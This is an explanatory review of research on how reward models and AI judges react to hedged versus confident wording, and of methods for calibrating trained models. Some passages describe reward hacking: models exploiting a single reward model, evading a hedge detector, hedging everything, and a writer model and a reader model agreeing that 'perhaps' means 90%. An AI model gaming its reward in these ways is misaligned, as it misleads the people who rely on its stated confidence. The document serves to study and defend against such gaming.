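A reward model's bias towards confident wording does not always carry over to the model trained with it. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of these reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B, its stated confidence did not change. Confidence rose only when they also penalised long responses, which made the model's answers shorter but left it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The researchers attribute this to training pressure moving from length to another feature that the reward model favoured. Hedges also add words, so a length penalty may itself encourage a model to drop them.

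Developers should measure the trained model's confidence as well as the reward model's bias. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published attempts to correct reward biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had gone away rather than moved to another feature.

### Evidence from AI judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as judges. In one task, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a response that was worded plainly, emphatically or with hedging. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct responses when they were plain, but only 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama-3-8B, the figure fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged responses. Human judges were almost equally accurate on plain responses (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%).

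Such a bias can reverse the ranking of two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when both gave plain answers. When the researchers added hedges only to the stronger model's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Some of the benchmark's hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", came close to declining to answer, so a judge could reasonably have treated a few of them as abstentions.

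Recent judges do much better on a harder version of the test. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired a hedged correct answer with an assertive false one. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Adding a warning about the bias to the prompt raised the last two to about 96%. The study did not report results for plain versions of the same pairs, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors came from the wording. Invented citations caused far more errors, and Gemma 4 chose the correct answer only 51% of the time when the false one cited fake authorities.

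The judge's instructions also affect how much assertive wording sways it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 points with an ordinary prompt, by 2 points or less with the best prompt, and by 8 to 14 points with the worst. Yin and colleagues used factual questions with clear answers, many of which the judges may have known. A judge that doesn't know the answer has less information besides the wording, so developers should also test judges on questions the judges can't answer.

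### What a paired test should look for

A paired test keeps the answer the same and changes only how confident it sounds. A judge that grades only correctness should give both versions the same verdict. A reward used in training should also take wording into account, because otherwise a model would get the same reward for "certainly" and "perhaps" and have no reason to use either word honestly. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer.

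The size of the gaps also matters. Suppose that hedging loses a points when the answer is right and gains b points when it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, hedging raises the expected reward when (1 − p)b is greater than pa. When a and b are both positive, this means

p < b/(a + b).

Suppose hedging lowers the reward for a right answer by a and raises the reward for a wrong answer by b. With a = 1 and b = 3, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 75% sure, the same threshold as for declining to answer when an error loses three points. If the reward model scores plain wording higher for wrong answers as well as right ones, b is negative and hedging always lowers the reward, however unsure the model is. If hedging loses nothing on right answers and gains something on wrong ones, the model earns the most reward by hedging every answer. A developer can estimate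 a and b from paired tests before training.

An AI judge's verdict can also change between runs of the same prompt, which can look like an effect of wording. To correct for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change when the prompt is altered. If adding hedges changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 4%, the hedges account for about 8%. They also found that judges with well-calibrated probabilities could still be biased, though they tested cues such as emotional tone rather than hedges.

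People should judge some of the same pairs, because a preference for a certain style is not always a fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) made this comparison for stylistic features such as verbosity. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with people's choices.

### Correcting the reward

Fein and colleagues corrected their reward models without retraining them. They averaged the internal activations separately for hedged answers and plain answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each new activation that lay along that direction. The table shows the results before and after the correction, with MMLU in the first column of figures and the average over all four question sets in the second.

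| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 38% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3% → 83% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6% → 70% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28% → 80% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2% → 47% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |

The corrected models preferred hedges selectively. After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the right answer 65% of the time on MMLU questions it could answer and 34% of the time on questions it got wrong. Before the correction, both figures were about 99%.

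However, this depends on the reward model's knowledge rather than the answering model's. The correction also reduces the penalty for unnecessary hedging, so a model trained on the new reward might hedge too much. Fein and colleagues did not train a model on that reward to find out.

Subtracting too much of the confidence directions can destroy useful information. A related test measured whether Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred higher stated confidence on questions it answered correctly. Removing the directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but subtracting one and a half times as much lowered it to 0.01.

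Leng and colleagues tried two other corrections. In PPO-M, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that raters had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. In PPO-C, they kept the reward model but removed the stated confidence before scoring the response, then adjusted the reward to

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score without the stated confidence, m is a running average of such scores and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, when it answered without reasoning first. The last column is the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one.

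| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 0.21 | 58.9% |
| Ordinary reward | 76.4% | 0.17 | 58.2% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 55.7% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 58.4% |

Both methods reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy. But on this test, neither made the model better than it was before preference training at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so most of the gain came from bringing its overall confidence closer to its accuracy.

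The PPO-C formula also favors extreme confidence reports because it is linear in s. The best report is 100% if the model expects an above-average score and 0% if it expects a below-average one, so 70% is never the best report, as with absolute error. When s is 0, the formula reduces to m, so a terrible answer with 0% confidence gets the same reward as an average one. Leng and colleagues asked for a confidence on only a quarter of the single-turn prompts and used the ordinary reward on the rest, which limits the damage. PPO-M has a similar weakness, because its training pairs only contrast high confidence with low, and no response is labeled as deserving a level in between.

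Developers who stop punishing hedges may need to guard against models that hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, sets a limit on free hedges based on the description's length. Each hedge beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. This discourages routine hedging, but it also penalises an honest description of a blurred picture with many doubtful details. A model could avoid the penalty by using hedges that the detector misses. The multiplier also works only for positive rewards, since it would make a negative reward less severe.

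### Scoring what readers conclude

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) scores a text by the forecasts that readers make from it, which tests whether hedges help readers rather than just counting them. Suppose a model writes a paragraph about an actor. A reader then sees a question about the actor's nationality and uses the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability. A proper scoring rule compares those probabilities with the right answer, and training rewards texts that lead to good forecasts. A Llama 2 7B model trained this way was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

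This score penalizes hedging everything. If a claim is 90% likely to be true and the text says so, the reader's expected Brier loss is 0.09. If the text says "possibly" and the reader takes that to mean 50%, the expected loss is 0.25. The score also penalizes bluffing, because a reader who believes a text that presents a 70% claim as certain will make an overconfident forecast.

Developers can't hire a person to read every training example, so another language model usually makes the forecasts, and the writing model could exploit this. The two models might come to treat "perhaps" as meaning 90%, which would earn a good score but mislead people. The writing model could also leave out difficult facts if the questions rarely cover them. Developers can reduce these risks by testing the texts on people and by choosing questions that the writing model cannot predict.

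*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several language models to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident a sentence sounds, and instructs them to ignore any knowledge of the subject. Averaging the ratings reduces the effect of errors specific to one model, but not of errors they all share.

Experiments suggest that well-placed hedges help people reject an AI's errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew which of an AI's messages were wrong added hedges only to those. Acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct messages did not change significantly. But real models can't identify their errors perfectly. When the researchers placed hedges using the AI's own uncertainty, acceptance of the errors left without hedges rose from 56% to 62%. Readers may take the absence of a hedge as a sign that a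 statement is reliable.

Zhou and colleagues also found that people treat plain statements as confident. Players in their trivia game relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. Overconfidence did more lasting harm than excessive caution. In one version of the game, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but sounded certain, while in another, five were right but sounded unsure. Over the next 30 questions, when the wording matched the facts again, players made the right choice 86% of the time in the first version and 98% in the second.

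### When reward models disagree

A developer can train several reward models on the same choices, for example with different random starting points, and compare their scores. Disagreement between the scores shows variation within the evaluator, which is separate from variation in the answering model's responses.

Training searches for responses with high rewards, so it tends to find those that a reward model overrates. If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them will probably get a high score only from that one. Developers can penalize such responses by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average, as in this invented example.

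| Response | Scores from three reward models | Average | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| Nonsense that exploits one reward model | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.02 |
| Unusual but honest answer | 4.0, 3.0, 1.0 | 2.67 | 1.42 |

Ranked by average alone, the nonsense comes above the ordinary answer. The penalty moves it to last place but also moves the honest answer below the ordinary one. Reward models may disagree about a response because it exploits one of them, or because they were trained on few examples like it. The second cause can apply to honest doubt. Hedges appeared in only about 5% of the texts that Zhou and colleagues examined, so every reward model may have had few training examples similar to a careful answer such as "the records conflict, but 1820 is more likely than 1830."

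An ensemble also doesn't help when its members share a bias. All five reward models in Fein and colleagues' study gave correct answers lower scores when they were hedged, so combining the models would not remove that penalty. More generally, Fein and colleagues argue that ensembles restrain rewards as a whole but cannot target one unwanted feature.

The developer must also make the reward models' scores comparable. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one reward model can score every response to a prompt 4 points higher than another and still predict the same choices. Suppose the first reward model gives A 0 and B 1, while the second gives A 4 and B 3. They rank A and B in opposite orders, but B's scores are closer together, so a penalty on the raw spread would favour B for no good reason. The developer can fix this by subtracting each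 reward model's score for a common reference answer from its other scores for that prompt.

It is safer to use disagreement to decide which responses people should check. If they find an exploit, the developer can lower its reward. If they find an unfamiliar kind of honest answer, the developer can add it to the reward models' training data.

### When raters disagree

Different reward models can give nearly the same score to a response that divides people, because each may have learned the average rating. Suppose every rater gives one piece of medical advice 5 out of 10, while half the raters give a second piece 9 and the other half give it 1. Both average 5, which hides the disagreement about the second piece. That disagreement matters if the low ratings came from doctors who noticed a dangerous dose.

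*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how developers commonly train reward models to predict the majority's choice and drop or give less weight to examples where raters disagree. This makes raters appear to agree more than they do. If each rater has a 70% chance of approving a response, a majority of three raters will approve it 78% of the time, and a majority of nine will approve it 90% of the time. Training on the individual votes would keep the figure at 70%.

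A distributional reward model goes further and predicts a range of ratings for each response, either as a probability for each rating or as a mean and a variance. Developers can train it on individual ratings with a proper score such as the log score or the CRPS. If the ratings are independent and normally distributed, the chance that a random rating of A exceeds a random rating of B is

Φ((mean of A − mean of B)/√(variance of A + variance of B)),

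where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. With means of 6 and 5 and variances of 0.5 each, A wins 84% of the time. With variances of 8, it wins only 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would record leads of 1.7 and 0.4, and the smaller lead would not show whether the answers were nearly equal or the raters were divided.

To learn these distributions reliably, a developer needs several ratings of the same response and a record of who gave them. Asking some raters the same question twice also helps, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that many ratings do not reflect a real preference. If a rater's answer changes from one day to the next, the variation resembles report noise and averaging will reduce it. But averaging would hide a real difference of opinion between two groups of raters who consistently give different answers.

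How a developer should use the distribution of ratings depends on why raters disagree. When low ratings may mean that a response is dangerous, it makes sense to reward the response according to its lowest ratings. On a disputed political question, the same rule would push the model towards bland answers that nobody dislikes. If most raters dislike hedges, a reward model that predicts the distribution will accurately predict their dislike, so the developer still needs answers checked for correctness to find out when the doubt was justified.
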